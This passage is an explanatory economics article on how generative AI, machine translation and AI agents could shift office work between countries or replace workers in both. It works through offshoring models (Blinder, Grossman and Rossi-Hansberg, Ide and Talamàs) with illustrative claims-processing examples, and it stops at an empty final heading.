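# AI translation and writing assistance, offshoring, and the replacement of white-collar workers across borders

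## What decided which office jobs could be done abroad before generative AI?

Offshoring means having work done in another country, either by a firm's own foreign staff or by an outside supplier. Since the 1990s, companies in rich countries have offshored a growing amount of office work, including bookkeeping, programming, customer service and insurance claims. Generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, can do some of this work itself, which leaves less for people in any country. It can also translate and improve what people abroad produce, which makes them easier to hire. Economists disagree about which effect is larger. Both act on an existing division of labour that resulted from wage gaps, language and a few practical obstacles.

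A health insurer with a claims clerk in Ohio could move the clerk's work to its own office in Manila, which is offshoring. It could also give the work to a contractor in Texas, which is outsourcing, or buying work from another firm or person, at home or abroad. If it hires a contractor in Manila, it is doing both. Such contractors make up the business process outsourcing (BPO) industry, which runs call centres, accounts, claims and other office functions for client firms.

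In both Manila cases a person still reads the claim. This is cross-border substitution, in which a worker in one country replaces a worker in another at the same task. With automation, software reads the form, checks it against the policy and pays, so the job disappears from Ohio and no matching job is created in Manila. Real cases are often a mix, with software paying the simple claims and a person somewhere handling the disputed ones.

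### The wage gap and what offsets it

Differences in pay make offshoring attractive. Baldwin and Dingel, in *Telemigration and Development*, use rough hourly pay figures for IT workers of $30.00 in Canada, $12.45 in China, $3.96 in Brazil and $2.34 in India, against $41.51 for American workers in computer and mathematical jobs. By these figures, an American worker costs almost eighteen times as much per hour as an Indian one.

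Hourly pay overstates the saving, though. Baldwin and Forslid (2023), in *Globotics and Development*, start from a simple rule: firms trade a good or service across a border when the gap in production cost is larger than the cost of separating buyer from seller. If software, equipment and other inputs cost the same everywhere, the gap comes only from labour:

saving = labour's share of home costs × (1 − foreign labour cost per unit ÷ home labour cost per unit)

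Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim takes the Ohio clerk one hour at $25 and requires $6.25 of other inputs, so labour is 80% of the cost. A clerk in Manila earns $5 an hour but needs an hour and a half, so her labour costs $7.50 per claim, or 30% as much. Moving the work then saves 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or 56%, which is $17.50 per claim. The insurer gains only if the other costs of buying from Manila are less than that. Economists call these trade costs, and they include the cost of misunderstandings and of checking the work.

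For office work the trade cost has several parts:

- **Language.** A clerk who misreads a doctor's note may pay the wrong claim. Baldwin and Dingel found that the jobs people can do remotely demand a better command of English than the jobs they cannot, so the work that is easiest to send down a wire is often the work most sensitive to language.
- **Uneven quality.** A buyer may struggle to tell a careful foreign supplier from a careless one until the mistakes arrive, and may have to pay someone at home to look for them.
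- **Supervision.** A manager in the next room can answer a question in ten seconds. At a distance the firm has to write its rules down, and plenty of office rules exist only in people's heads.
- **Time zones.** These matter for live conversation and much less for a batch of claims that staff can process overnight.
- **Law.** Rules on licences and personal data can forbid a transfer or make it expensive.
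- **Trust.** The supplier handles medical records and money, and a client has little practical recourse against a firm on another continent.

The freelance marketplace Upwork reduces the uncertainty of hiring abroad by showing clients each freelancer's record and holding payments in escrow, according to *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019). Ozimek was Upwork's chief economist at the time, so he had an interest in this claim. Even with those protections, American clients on the site hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, which Ozimek attributes partly to shared language and culture.

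Call centres show most clearly how language decided where work went. Callers hear agents live, so nobody can correct a clumsy sentence before it reaches the customer. India and the Philippines had many graduates who had studied in English, a legacy of British and American rule, and who would work for a fraction of American pay. French companies went to Morocco and Tunisia for the same reason. Time differences were a smaller obstacle than language, because agents in Manila would work at night for extra pay, but extra pay could not supply fluent English speakers where there were few. Language also mattered in other remote work. Baldwin and Forslid cite a study of Upwork contracts in which the three biggest hiring countries were the United States, Australia and Britain, and the three biggest suppliers were the Philippines, India and Bangladesh. Baldwin and Dingel estimate that, among G20 economies,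 a shared language is associated with roughly 50% more trade in business services.

### Counting the jobs that could move

In the mid-2000s, American economists tried to count the jobs that could move abroad. In the best-known attempt, *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder (2007) sorted 817 occupations using O*NET, a database that describes the tasks in each American job. He first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, as with a dentist or a child care worker, the job could not move. He then asked whether the worker had to be physically close to the rest of the work unit. If not, as with a programmer, he classed the job as highly offshorable. For the remaining jobs, he asked whether the whole unit had to stay in the country. Most factories could move abroad, so their workers counted as offshorable, but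 workers at an oil field did not because the field had to stay where it was.

He then scored each occupation that might move abroad on a scale up to 100. Data entry keyers and programmers got 100, and the roughly 239,000 insurance claims and policy processing clerks got 93. He counted 22.2% of 2004 jobs (28.9 million) as offshorable on his strictest definition, 25.6% on a middle one and 29.0% (37.8 million) on the loosest. A job's score had almost no correlation with its pay or its workers' education.

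Blinder scored the occupations using his own judgement and compared his results with those of a human resources professional who worked independently. They agreed on whether an occupation could move abroad at all in 587 of 799 cases, but their rankings of the jobs both thought could move had a correlation of only 0.38. Blinder's ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with a mechanical index built from O*NET ratings. He also assumed that the communications technology of his day would improve steadily, without breakthroughs.

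Another method relies on where workers are located rather than on an analyst's judgement. The economists J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer, who introduced it in *Tradable Services*, reasoned that if a service needs the buyer and seller in one place, its workers will be spread around the country much as its customers are. If the workers cluster, other regions must be buying from them, and a service sold across state lines might also be sold across national borders. For instance, Jensen and Kletzer (2008) point out in *"Fear" and Offshoring* that Seattle's share of American software-publishing jobs was about 18 times its share of the population, which local demand for software could not explain.

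The Gini coefficient measures how clustered an industry's jobs are. It is zero when they are spread exactly like all other jobs and approaches one as they bunch together. In an example from Eliasson, Hansson and Lindvert (2010), *Jobs and Exposure to International Trade within the Service Sector in Sweden*, three regions hold 50%, 30% and 20% of all employment but 15%, 30% and 55% of one industry's, which gives a Gini of about 0.46. Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, treat anything with a Gini of 0.1 or more as tradable, after adjusting for places where demand itself is concentrated. Eliasson and colleagues preferred a threshold between 0.20 and 0.30 for Sweden.

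The occupation table in Jensen and Kletzer's 2010 chapter puts only about 28% of American workers above the cut-off for tradable occupations. Other economists usually quote 38% from this work as the share in tradable occupations, but that figure is closer to Jensen and Kletzer's count by industry, which was about 40%.

Clustering fails as a test for some jobs. Manicurists cluster in big cities, but their work can't be done from abroad. The test makes the opposite error with claims clerks. Office and administrative support workers are found in every town, so it classes 93% of them as non-tradable. When Jensen and Kletzer scored the same jobs by their tasks, counting computer use and information processing in favour of tradability and face-to-face contact against it, 64% of office support workers landed in the most tradable group. The task scores are surely the better guide for clerical work,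 because clerks can be everywhere simply because every firm once needed one nearby, even if firms no longer do.

Collins (2010), in *Comment on "Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs"*, adds that clustering inside the United States may reflect state insurance rules or bar exams, which have different implications for trade with other countries. Strong clustering can even mean that an American industry is too good at its work to lose it to other countries.

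The pandemic prompted a third test, in which Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman classified occupations by whether people could do them from home. Baldwin and Dingel warn against reading the result as a list of jobs that could go abroad. Working from home keeps the same worker in the job, while offshoring gives it to someone abroad, who must have the skills, the language and enough understanding of the client's customers to take over. For example, a public relations specialist in Seattle may be able to work from home even though a specialist in Hanoi would not be a perfect substitute.

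The estimates differ largely because the researchers counted different things. Blinder looked ahead a decade or two. The McKinsey Global Institute looked about five years ahead, counted only moves to developing countries, and estimated 11% of service jobs across the rich world. Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll also estimated 11%, for American jobs, but they considered only occupations where some offshoring had already happened or was planned. None of these numbers is a forecast of jobs lost, as Blinder said repeatedly.

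### Why "could move" did not mean "did move"

Jensen and Kletzer argued in 2008 that only about a third of tradable service jobs would face serious competition from low-wage countries in the medium term. Many tradable services, such as engineering and software, need more skill, and the United States tends to export such work and import work that needs less. They found little sign that services trade had affected the labour market up to then, since employment had grown about as fast in tradable services as in non-tradable ones.

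A decade later Ozimek matched Blinder's scores to job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Working from home had grown faster in the high-scoring occupations, which suggests that employers used better communications at least partly to hire or keep people at a distance within the country. These findings are evidence against the more alarming readings of Blinder, but they do not show that little work moved abroad. Employment in an occupation can grow at home even as a good deal of its work moves abroad, if demand rises quickly enough, as it did for software.

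Trade data give another rough check. In 2019 the United States imported about $11 billion of "other business services" from India, which include accounting, legal, consulting and similar work. Baldwin and Dingel treat all of this as wages and estimate that it equals 2.38 million full-time Indian jobs. In their model, cutting the effective distance between the two countries by a quarter would raise the trade by about 18% and add some 420,000 jobs. Treating every dollar as pay inflates the count, while leaving out computer services, which the statistics record separately, lowers it. Still, the total is far below the 29 to 38 million American jobs that Blinder thought could move. Baldwin and Dingel caution that their model assumes trade responds smoothly to falling costs, and they sketch another in which a modest fall could cause a large shift.

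### Exposure scores and difference-in-differences

Research on AI and jobs relies on AI exposure scores, which are closely related to Blinder's index and measure how much of a job's content AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically list an occupation's tasks, have people or a language model judge each one, and add up the results. If a claims clerk has ten equally important tasks and AI could do or greatly speed up six, the score is 0.6. A roofer with one such task out of ten scores 0.1. Like Blinder's index, the score measures what could happen rather than what has happened, so the clerk's 0.6 does not mean that 60% of clerks will lose their jobs, or even that any insurer has bought the software.

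Economists often measure what did happen by comparing exposed and less exposed groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose employers in Ohio advertised 1,000 claims-clerk jobs a month before a new AI tool appeared and 800 a month afterwards, a fall of 20%. Over the same period, adverts for roofers fell from 500 to 475, or 5%. If adverts for clerks would also have fallen by 5% without the tool, its estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 15 percentage points.

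The method depends on that stand-in being accurate. If insurers were already cutting back for reasons that did not affect roofing, such as a merger or a bad year for claims, the method would wrongly attribute those cuts to AI. A researcher can check whether the two groups moved together over several earlier years, but this cannot rule out a shock that arrived at the same time as the tool. An insurer that automated its claims work would produce the same 15-point gap in the Ohio adverts as one that sent the work to Manila, so a researcher also needs data from Manila to tell the two apart.

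## When does AI move a task abroad, and when does it replace the worker in both countries?

An insurer can decide separately for each task in a claims job whether to move it abroad or automate it. Clerks type in forms, look up policies, ring doctors and argue with claimants, and each of these tasks may be cheapest in a different place. Much of the economics of offshoring builds on a model that divides work into tasks like this. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg first set out the model in a 2006 working paper, *Trading Tasks*, and other economists have cited the published version (2008) well over a thousand times.

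### The cut-off between home and abroad

In the model, making any product takes a long list of tasks, ranked from the easiest to do abroad to the hardest. Each task has a friction multiplier, the number of foreign hours needed to replace one home hour after allowing for explaining, transmitting and correcting the work. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg write the multiplier as β × t(i), and it is never below one. The term t(i) is specific to the task, while β reflects the general state of communications, so a better telephone network lowers the multiplier for every task.

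A firm sends a task abroad when the multiplier times the foreign wage, w\*, comes to less than the home wage, w. The cut-off task, I, costs the same in both places:

w = β × t(I) × w\*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior claims examiner costs $50 an hour in Ohio and $15 in Manila. Any task with a multiplier below 3.33 (50 ÷ 15) will move to Manila. Data entry, with a multiplier of 1.5, would cost $22.50 there, and a policy check, at 2.5, would cost $37.50, so both move. Settling a disputed claim, at 3.6, would cost $54 there, so it stays in Ohio.

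Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg mention several explanations that other economists had proposed for why some tasks have higher multipliers, but do not commit to any of them. In these explanations, multipliers differ because some tasks follow rules that a manager can write down, some depend on shared background that takes years to acquire, and some require physical presence. None of these traits corresponds closely to skill, which fits Blinder's finding that a job's offshorability was almost unrelated to its pay.

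AI help with language and quality enters the model as a lower multiplier. The fit is imperfect because Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg mostly studied falls in β, which lower the cost of doing every task abroad by the same proportion. Machine translation would help a lot with a phone call between a Polish agent and an American claimant but hardly at all with typing in numbers. It could therefore change the order of tasks on the list as well as move the cut-off.

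### Why cheaper offshoring can raise pay at home

In the model, when offshoring gets cheaper and more tasks move abroad, the home workers who used to do them can gain. Firms save on the tasks they were already buying abroad, and those savings have much the same effect as if home workers in the same line had become more productive. Industries that use a lot of this labour gain the most, so they expand and compete for workers, which pushes up pay. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect. Tasks that have only just moved contribute almost nothing to it, because a task at the cut-off costs the same in both countries.

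In the simplest version, a small country makes two goods and sells them at world prices. The percentage rise in the home wage is then:

[I ÷ (1 − I)] × [average multiplier of the offshored tasks ÷ multiplier at the cut-off] × percentage fall in β

Suppose a fifth of clerical tasks are already abroad, with multipliers that rise evenly from 1 to 3.33 and so average 2.17. If β falls by 10%, clerical pay at home rises by 0.25 × 0.65 × 10%, or about 1.6%. If no clerical tasks were abroad to begin with, the gain would be zero.

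Two other effects can work against the home worker. In a country large enough to move world prices, extra output of the goods that use this labour most makes those goods cheaper, and that drags down the pay of the people who make them. Displaced workers also need something else to do. With a fifth of tasks abroad, the economy behaves as though it had 25% more clerical workers than it really has. Where a country makes only one good, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg show that pay rises only if

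σ × γ × η > 1 − θ

Here θ is the share of these tasks in the firm's costs, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute them for its other work. η is the steepness of the multipliers around the cut-off, and γ rises from zero when none of the tasks are done abroad to one when all of them are. In the clerical example, γ × η is about 0.39. If σ is 1, clerical pay rises when clerical tasks make up 70% of the firm's costs and falls when they make up 50%.

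Because γ starts at zero, the first bit of offshoring in this version always lowers pay. American firms had already sent plenty of programming and customer service abroad before generative AI, so a further fall in friction would save them money on a large amount of work already done there. Office work in Japanese or Danish has largely stayed at home because of the language, so those savings would be small. If translation suddenly made that work tradable, the model implies that its workers would at first face displacement with little of the offsetting gain.

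The same mechanism applies to skilled staff when skilled tasks become easier to move abroad. In the small two-good economy, their pay rises. In a large economy, the price effect pushes their pay down and less-skilled workers' pay up, so offshoring accountancy could leave an accountant worse off and a warehouse worker better off.

These results describe an economy after it has adjusted. In the model, wages move until everybody has a job, and nobody spends a year looking for one, so average clerical pay can rise even if a particular clerk in Ohio has a ruinous decade. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also didn't measure the size of the effects. They thought this would be hard because trade statistics record the full value of what crosses a border rather than the work added in each country. Wright (2013), in *Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring*, adapted the model to jobs, comparing the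 workers displaced by offshoring with those firms hire because lower costs let them produce more.

### A machine as the third option

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's firm can choose only between people in two places. Generative AI adds another choice, with a price of its own: the cost of running the machine, m, plus the cost of having a person check its work, v. Folding β into a single multiplier t, the firm picks the lowest of

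w (home), t × w\* (abroad), and m + v (machine plus checking)

The disputed claim shows how the answer can change twice. These figures are illustrative, like those above.

| | Home worker | Foreign worker | Machine plus checking | Who does the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | $50 | 3.6 × $15 = $54 | Not available | Home worker |
| AI assists both workers | $40 | 2 × $15 = $30 | $45 | Foreign worker |
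| The machine gets cheaper | $40 | 2 × $15 = $30 | $10 | Machine |

In the middle row, AI drafts letters and summarises the file, so the Ohio examiner finishes in 48 minutes instead of an hour. The Manila examiner gets the same help, and AI also makes their English fluent and idiomatic and explains unfamiliar medical terms, which cuts their time from 3.6 hours to two. AI can attempt the claim alone, but it makes so many mistakes that the insurer would have to spend perhaps $40 on a person to check the work, plus $5 on computing. The insurer therefore moves the task to Manila. Later, AI becomes reliable enough that the claim needs only $9 of checking and $1 of computing. Both examiners then lose the task, though someone still spends about eleven minutes checking the claim at Ohio pay.

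AI assistance moved the task abroad only because it cut the foreign cost by a larger percentage (44%) than the home cost (20%). Had it cut both by 20%, Ohio would have cost $40 and Manila $43.20, and the claim would have stayed in Ohio. With a 25% cut abroad, Manila would still have cost $40.50, fifty cents more than Ohio. In this example, the foreign cost has to fall by about 26% before Manila becomes cheaper.

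Evidence that AI makes foreign workers faster or better does not show that employers will send them more work, because that also depends on how much AI helps the workers they would replace. If the foreign worker's main handicap was language, there is reason to expect AI to help them more than an examiner in Ohio, whose English needs little correction. If the handicap was not knowing how a particular insurer settles disputes with a particular hospital, a general-purpose assistant may not help either worker much.

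Whether AI saves a firm money depends on the cost of checking its work as well as the price of the software. Software that costs pennies to run may save nothing if an expert must redo its work. Many of the same things make work hard to check whether a foreign supplier or a machine does it, such as unwritten rules and mistakes that surface months later. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, cited by Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, argue that routine tasks are easier to offshore because people can exchange the necessary information with fewer misunderstandings. Clear instructions also make a task easier to automate. The tasks that firms offshored first may therefore be among the first they automate, even though the workers doing them earn low wages.

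An early report, Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* (2025), covered research by MIT's NANDA project, which found that companies were getting real gains from AI by replacing business process outsourcing suppliers and external agencies, not by cutting their own staff. Aditya Challapally, who contributed to the research, told Axios that there did not seem to be any layoffs and that the jobs most affected were already low priority or outsourced. Axios described the affected workers as offshore, but an external agency can be in the same country as its client, and a contract is easier to end than a permanent job. The finding is therefore better evidence that AI affected outsourced work before in-house work than that it affected offshore work before domestic work.

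### Cheap foreign labour as a brake on automation

In the middle row of the table, an employer with no foreign supplier would automate the task as soon as a machine could do it for less than $40. Once a supplier in Manila can do it for $30, a machine that does it for $35 is no longer worth buying. AI assistance can therefore delay full automation of a task by making foreign workers more useful.

In *Double Whammy?*, Nordås and Klügl (2022) found this feedback in a computer simulation of engineers and the manufacturers that hire them. Manufacturers automate when it is profitable, and the most productive ones gain the biggest cost advantage. Importing cheap engineering services, for instance from India, raises the level of productivity a firm needs for automation to be profitable, so fewer firms automate at any given time. Over the short to medium term, skills shortages were more likely than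 idle engineers. After about 20 simulated years, however, automation could cut demand for professionals substantially.

Other kinds of trade sped up automation. When engineering firms sold AI-enabled software abroad, they collected data from foreign customers and used it to improve the product, which encouraged manufacturers at home to automate sooner. Larger, more integrated markets had the same effect, because a technology becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Openness to trade therefore has no single effect on automation, since only cheap imported labour slows it.

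The 20-year horizon is a weak guide today. Nordås and Klügl published their results in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and placed AI in manufacturing on the slow early part of its adoption curve. Their mechanism still applies if adoption is faster, but it delays automation only while the foreign worker is cheaper than the machine. If the machine costs $10, as in the bottom row, the Manila examiner would have to accept less than $5 an hour to get the task back.

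### Baldwin's wave and Acemoglu's narrow path

Richard Baldwin, a trade economist at the business school IMD, expects the outcome in the middle row to be common. In his December 2024 lecture, *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation* (Baldwin 2024), he argued that generative AI will make foreign and domestic remote workers better substitutes for each other and so "turbocharge" trade in intermediate services, which firms buy to produce other things. Remote workers in rich countries tend to be more productive but also more expensive. He argued that AI narrows the gap in productivity and quality but not the gap in wages. He drew partly on an experiment with American and South African workers, from which Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025), in *Research*, concluded that AI makes the two groups more interchangeable.

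Baldwin also warned in a July 2024 article that simultaneous speech translation would expose English speakers to much tougher competition. The warning applies to English speakers in Manila and Delhi as well as Ohio, since a Vietnamese or Colombian agent with good translation software could bid for their work too. IMA India, a business information firm, notes in a report on one of Baldwin's talks that the shift might both help and hurt India, whose business and professional services are among its fastest-growing exports.

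Baldwin also pointed to exports of modern services, which had grown by 59% in emerging economies since 2016 and by 41% in developed ones. Most of that growth came before generative AI was in wide use, so it shows that foreign suppliers were already gaining ground but doesn't measure how much AI added.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey bases a similar forecast on the observation that AI often helps less-skilled workers most. He told The Hill, in *How AI could make workers more productive*, that businesses could replace skilled workers with less-skilled, cheaper ones, and that this might lead to a significant wave of offshoring. But hiring less-skilled workers doesn't necessarily mean hiring abroad. A less-skilled worker may live in Alabama, and a foreign worker may be highly skilled but unfamiliar with American clients. AI that closes a skill gap causes offshoring only where that gap had kept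 the work at home.

A later article, *Virtual migration* (Frey, 2025), argued that remote work of this kind could raise growth and reduce income gaps between countries. But as Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg point out, a firm that moves a task abroad pays the foreign wage and keeps the saving, while a worker who migrates to a rich country gets the benefit by earning the higher wage there. Foreign workers' wages catch up only if enough firms compete for them. In the middle row of the table, pay in Manila could rise by a third, from $15 to $20 an hour, before workers in Ohio became competitive again, provided no machine undercut both groups first.

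Baldwin largely sets aside the possibility that AI will replace workers in both countries. He writes in his lecture slides that generative AI "doesn't automate work" and instead augments workers, much as office software does. He reasons that service jobs, unlike factory lines, involve many unfinished tasks and messy compromises, so workers will use the time they save to do more and better work. He calls this a conjecture. It is plausible for a consultant whose report could always be more thorough, but less so for a claims department that has a fixed number of claims to settle. His comparison with office software described the chatbots of 2024 reasonably well, but AI agents now carry out long office and programming tasks with little human help. Any forecast of whether AI will move a task abroad or replace both workers has to include the price of having AI do the task, and Baldwin in effect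 assumes that this price is too high to matter.

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, doubts the wave of offshoring because, he argues, AI would have to be good enough to translate yet not good enough to do the job itself. In the table's terms, friction must fall enough that the foreign worker costs less than the home worker, and the machine must still cost more than the foreign worker. These conditions are hard to meet together because the same systems do both the translating and the work.

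How long AI helps foreign workers do a task before replacing them depends on the task. Software that can translate a Spanish-speaking customer's complaint into English, and the agent's answer back into Spanish, has much of what it needs to write the answer itself, so this stage may be very short for customer service by text. Translation also helps a structural engineer in Hanoi work for an American client, but most of the value of that work lies in the calculations and in a judgement that somebody must be accountable for. AI could master the English long before an insurer would accept its judgement on the safety of a bridge.

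Acemoglu's forecast of automation leaves more room for offshoring than his warning about the narrow path suggests. In *Will AI Replace Workers?*, a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review of AI* that the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, he expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He argues that AI is far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and that organisations take a long time to reorganise around any new technology. If he is right, AI will stay expensive for most office work, and foreign workers who use it will have years to compete.

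His main historical example supports the opposite conclusion, though. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers got little from speech recognition for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and incompatible systems. Translation and writing tools can get stuck in the same way, and then the foreign worker's costs fall slowly too. The essay also treats AI's successes in programming as largely confined to tidy laboratory conditions, but AI agents now write production software. Programming is among the most heavily offshored office jobs, so AI may replace workers early in the field where Baldwin's wave of offshoring had the best start. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) describes research by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which the direction of trade likewise depends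 on how capable AI becomes.

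## How does the world division of office work change as AI becomes more capable?

When AI takes over part of an insurer's work, the people around it change jobs too. A good clerk may move up to examiner, or an examiner may go back to handling ordinary claims. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026) models these moves across an advanced and an emerging economy with AI agents, programs that can carry out a job by themselves. In the model, offshoring falls when the agents have only routine knowledge and rises when they have expert knowledge.

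### How a team shares out hard problems

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, worked out the mechanics for a single economy. People differ in knowledge, z, which is the share of problems a person can solve alone. Nobody knows how hard a problem is until somebody has tried it. It therefore pays to have less knowledgeable people ("workers") try everything first and pass up whatever defeats them to more knowledgeable people ("solvers"). Each request takes up h of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver is fully busy with n workers when

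h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose a clerk spends a day on each claim and can settle 80% of them, and an examiner needs half a day to help with each claim a clerk can't settle. Ten clerks pass two claims a day to the examiner, which fills the examiner's day, so n, the number of clerks per examiner, is 10. If the examiner can settle 95% of all claims, the team settles 9.5 a day. Working separately, the same eleven people would settle 8.95. If the clerks could settle only 60%, the examiner could support only five of them. Better clerks therefore allow a larger team, and because the best examiners gain most from a larger team, they end up with the best clerks.

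Teams can also span borders. Without AI, the advanced economy specialises in solving problems and the emerging economy in routine work, so an examiner in Ohio might take the hard cases from clerks in Manila. Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005) studied such teams in a model without AI. In that model, opening the border gave every worker in the poorer "South" a better match, but in the richer "North" only the best workers got one. Wage inequality rose in the South but not necessarily in the North.

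### Agents as clerks and agents as examiners

In Ide and Talamàs's model, each AI agent uses one unit of computing power and does exactly what a person with the same knowledge would do. All the agents are equally knowledgeable. Ide and Talamàs argue that this makes AI different from offshoring, because AI adds a large number of identical workers, while a large foreign workforce always includes people with varied experience. They also assume that there is more computing power than people can use in their teams, so some agents work alone, and renting any agent costs as much as it could earn working alone.

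"Basic" AI has about as much knowledge as the people who were workers before it arrived. It provides cheap routine labour, which makes solvers more valuable. The best examiners switch to supervising AI agents, and the most able clerks become examiners. The remaining clerks compete with the agents and get help from less knowledgeable people than before. "Advanced" AI has about as much knowledge as the former solvers. It can answer hard questions cheaply, which pushes the weaker examiners back into routine work but gives the least knowledgeable clerks access to expert help.

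The table gives each person's pay in claims settled per day. The figures come from solving the one-economy model with values Ide and Talamàs use in their charts: knowledge spread evenly across the population, half a day for each request, and agents that can settle 42.5% (basic) or 85% (advanced) of claims.

| Share of claims the person can settle alone | Before AI | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
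| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An experienced examiner who can settle 85% of claims earns almost 50% more when basic AI arrives, but 15% less than before AI if the AI agents are equally good. The least knowledgeable clerks earn 25% less with basic AI and about 20% more with advanced AI. The sizes of these changes depend on the chosen values, but Ide and Talamàs prove that people who know exactly as much as the AI always lose. They also prove that the most knowledgeable people always gain, as long as the AI cannot solve everything and helping a worker doesn't take too long.

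In the two-region model, all the compute is in the advanced economy. Basic AI therefore gives that economy a new domestic supply of routine labour for its problem-solvers to supervise, so its net exports of problem-solving fall. According to IESE's summary of the research, the most knowledgeable employees in the emerging economy move up into problem-solving, and if enough of them do, the country could begin to export it. Manila's best clerks might then handle the claims that an American insurer's software can't resolve. Its other clerks would fare much worse because they do the same work as the AI agents.

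Advanced AI instead adds solvers to the advanced economy, which then exports more problem-solving. The extra solvers need workers to bring them problems, so demand for routine work in the emerging economy grows. A clerk in Manila could gain, while a team leader there who used to answer the clerk's questions could lose. If AI started out basic and became advanced, offshoring of routine work might therefore fall and later recover. Ide and Talamàs compare the world before and after each kind of AI, but they don't address how long a clerk would have to wait between the fall and the recovery.

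The same AI can also be basic in one country and advanced in another. People have to know more to become solvers in an economy with a more knowledgeable population or better communications. An AI agent good enough for routine work in Ohio might therefore count as an expert in a poorer country. This applies most clearly to work for local customers, such as keeping a Philippine shop's accounts. But a Manila call centre with American clients already competes in a market where American expertise sets the standard.

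### How far the assumptions hold

The global paper is theoretical. The replication code for the paper (2025) uses only model computations and simulations, with no outside data, so the paper cannot show how many jobs would move. Its predictions also depend on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that there is always more work to do.

This assumption explains why anyone would still hire a clerk who can settle 30% of claims when an agent can settle 85%. An agent working alone settles 0.85 claims a day. If it answers questions instead, it can support nearly three such clerks, who together settle about 2.4 claims a day. This is a better use of the agent as long as more claims are waiting. But an insurer has a limited number of claims, and once it has enough agents to settle every claim that an agent can settle, employing the clerks doesn't increase the number settled.

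In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, shows that if compute outgrows the available work, the price of compute falls to zero and people who know no more than an autonomous agent stop working. Ide and Talamàs reach the same result in an appendix. The forecast that advanced AI will increase offshoring is therefore much more convincing for software, where cheaper work tends to create new projects, than for insurance claims.

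Another assumption is that an AI agent can perfectly replace a person with the same knowledge. Real systems are "jagged", meaning better than people at some things and worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) presents a later model with two kinds of knowledge, in which AI is ahead in one and people are ahead in the other. In this model, improving AI where it is weak sometimes raises wages, even though people then have fewer problems to solve.

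Suppose agents pass ten claims to an examiner, who can settle four. The other six require medical knowledge that only the agent has and knowledge of a particular hospital that only the examiner has, and the two cannot combine what they know. The agent then learns more about the hospital and settles five of those six, along with one of the examiner's four. The examiner now receives four claims and can settle three. The success rate rises from 40% to 75%, so each hour of the examiner's time is worth more. If the two could combine their knowledge perfectly, they would already have settled those five claims together, and the agent's improvement would only take work away from the examiner. The effect therefore depends on whether they can combine their knowledge, which a single scale from basic to advanced cannot show.

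Placing all the compute in the advanced economy is a simplification, but it limits what governments elsewhere can achieve by regulating AI. If the Philippines banned autonomous agents, an insurer in Ohio could still run them on American computers, and Manila's clerks would still have to compete with them. In the global model, a ban in the emerging economy alone does little for its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people. A worldwide restriction would shift more of the gains towards lower-skilled workers. In conference slides, Ide and Talamàs conclude that only countries that host the compute can meaningfully regulate autonomy.

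Firms in poorer countries must also pay for agents that run abroad. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this cost using Brazil's national accounts. When a Brazilian accounting firm with local clients replaces staff with a foreign agent, part of what those clients pay leaves the country. If the foreign supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving, further use of agents in local services lowers Brazil's value added (output minus payments for the agents, at constant prices), however cheap the agents are to run. The threshold is higher, at about 66%, for firms whose products are traded internationally, because they can expand and earn foreign currency to pay for the agents.

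These thresholds apply once pay has fallen to the lowest level people will accept, and Levy Yeyati had no data on how much of the saving suppliers keep. The higher threshold fits a Manila call centre better because it sells abroad. But if AI agents also push down the world price of call-centre work, exports have to grow faster to preserve the country's income.

AI's immediate effect on workforces will differ between countries. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much of each country's work people could delegate to AI agents, gives 51.9% for the United States and 27.8% for India. Farming countries such as Burundi, at 14.7%, score lowest. India's lower score doesn't mean its office workers are less exposed than American ones, since an office job in Bangalore may resemble an American one far more than it resembles farming.

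The global model has no explicit language barrier. The closest equivalent in the single-economy version is h, the time it takes to help someone. If translation software cut this from half a day to a quarter of a day, the examiner in the first example could support 20 clerks instead of 10. Ide and Talamàs note that faster communication always moves people from problem-solving into routine work, because the best solvers can run larger teams. Basic AI moves people the other way, so the effects of translation and automation on the kinds of jobs people hold could partly offset each other.

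That calculation treats all communication alike, but machine translation mainly reduces the cost of working across a language border. *Organizing Offshoring*, by Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, separates the cost of passing on knowledge internationally from the cost of doing so locally, and the difference between the two helps decide whether a firm offshores. Adding this distinction to the AI model would make it a better guide to what happens when a Polish or Vietnamese clerk becomes able to talk to an American examiner. Language can also affect who gets to use AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) found that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

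### What changes when AI can work alone

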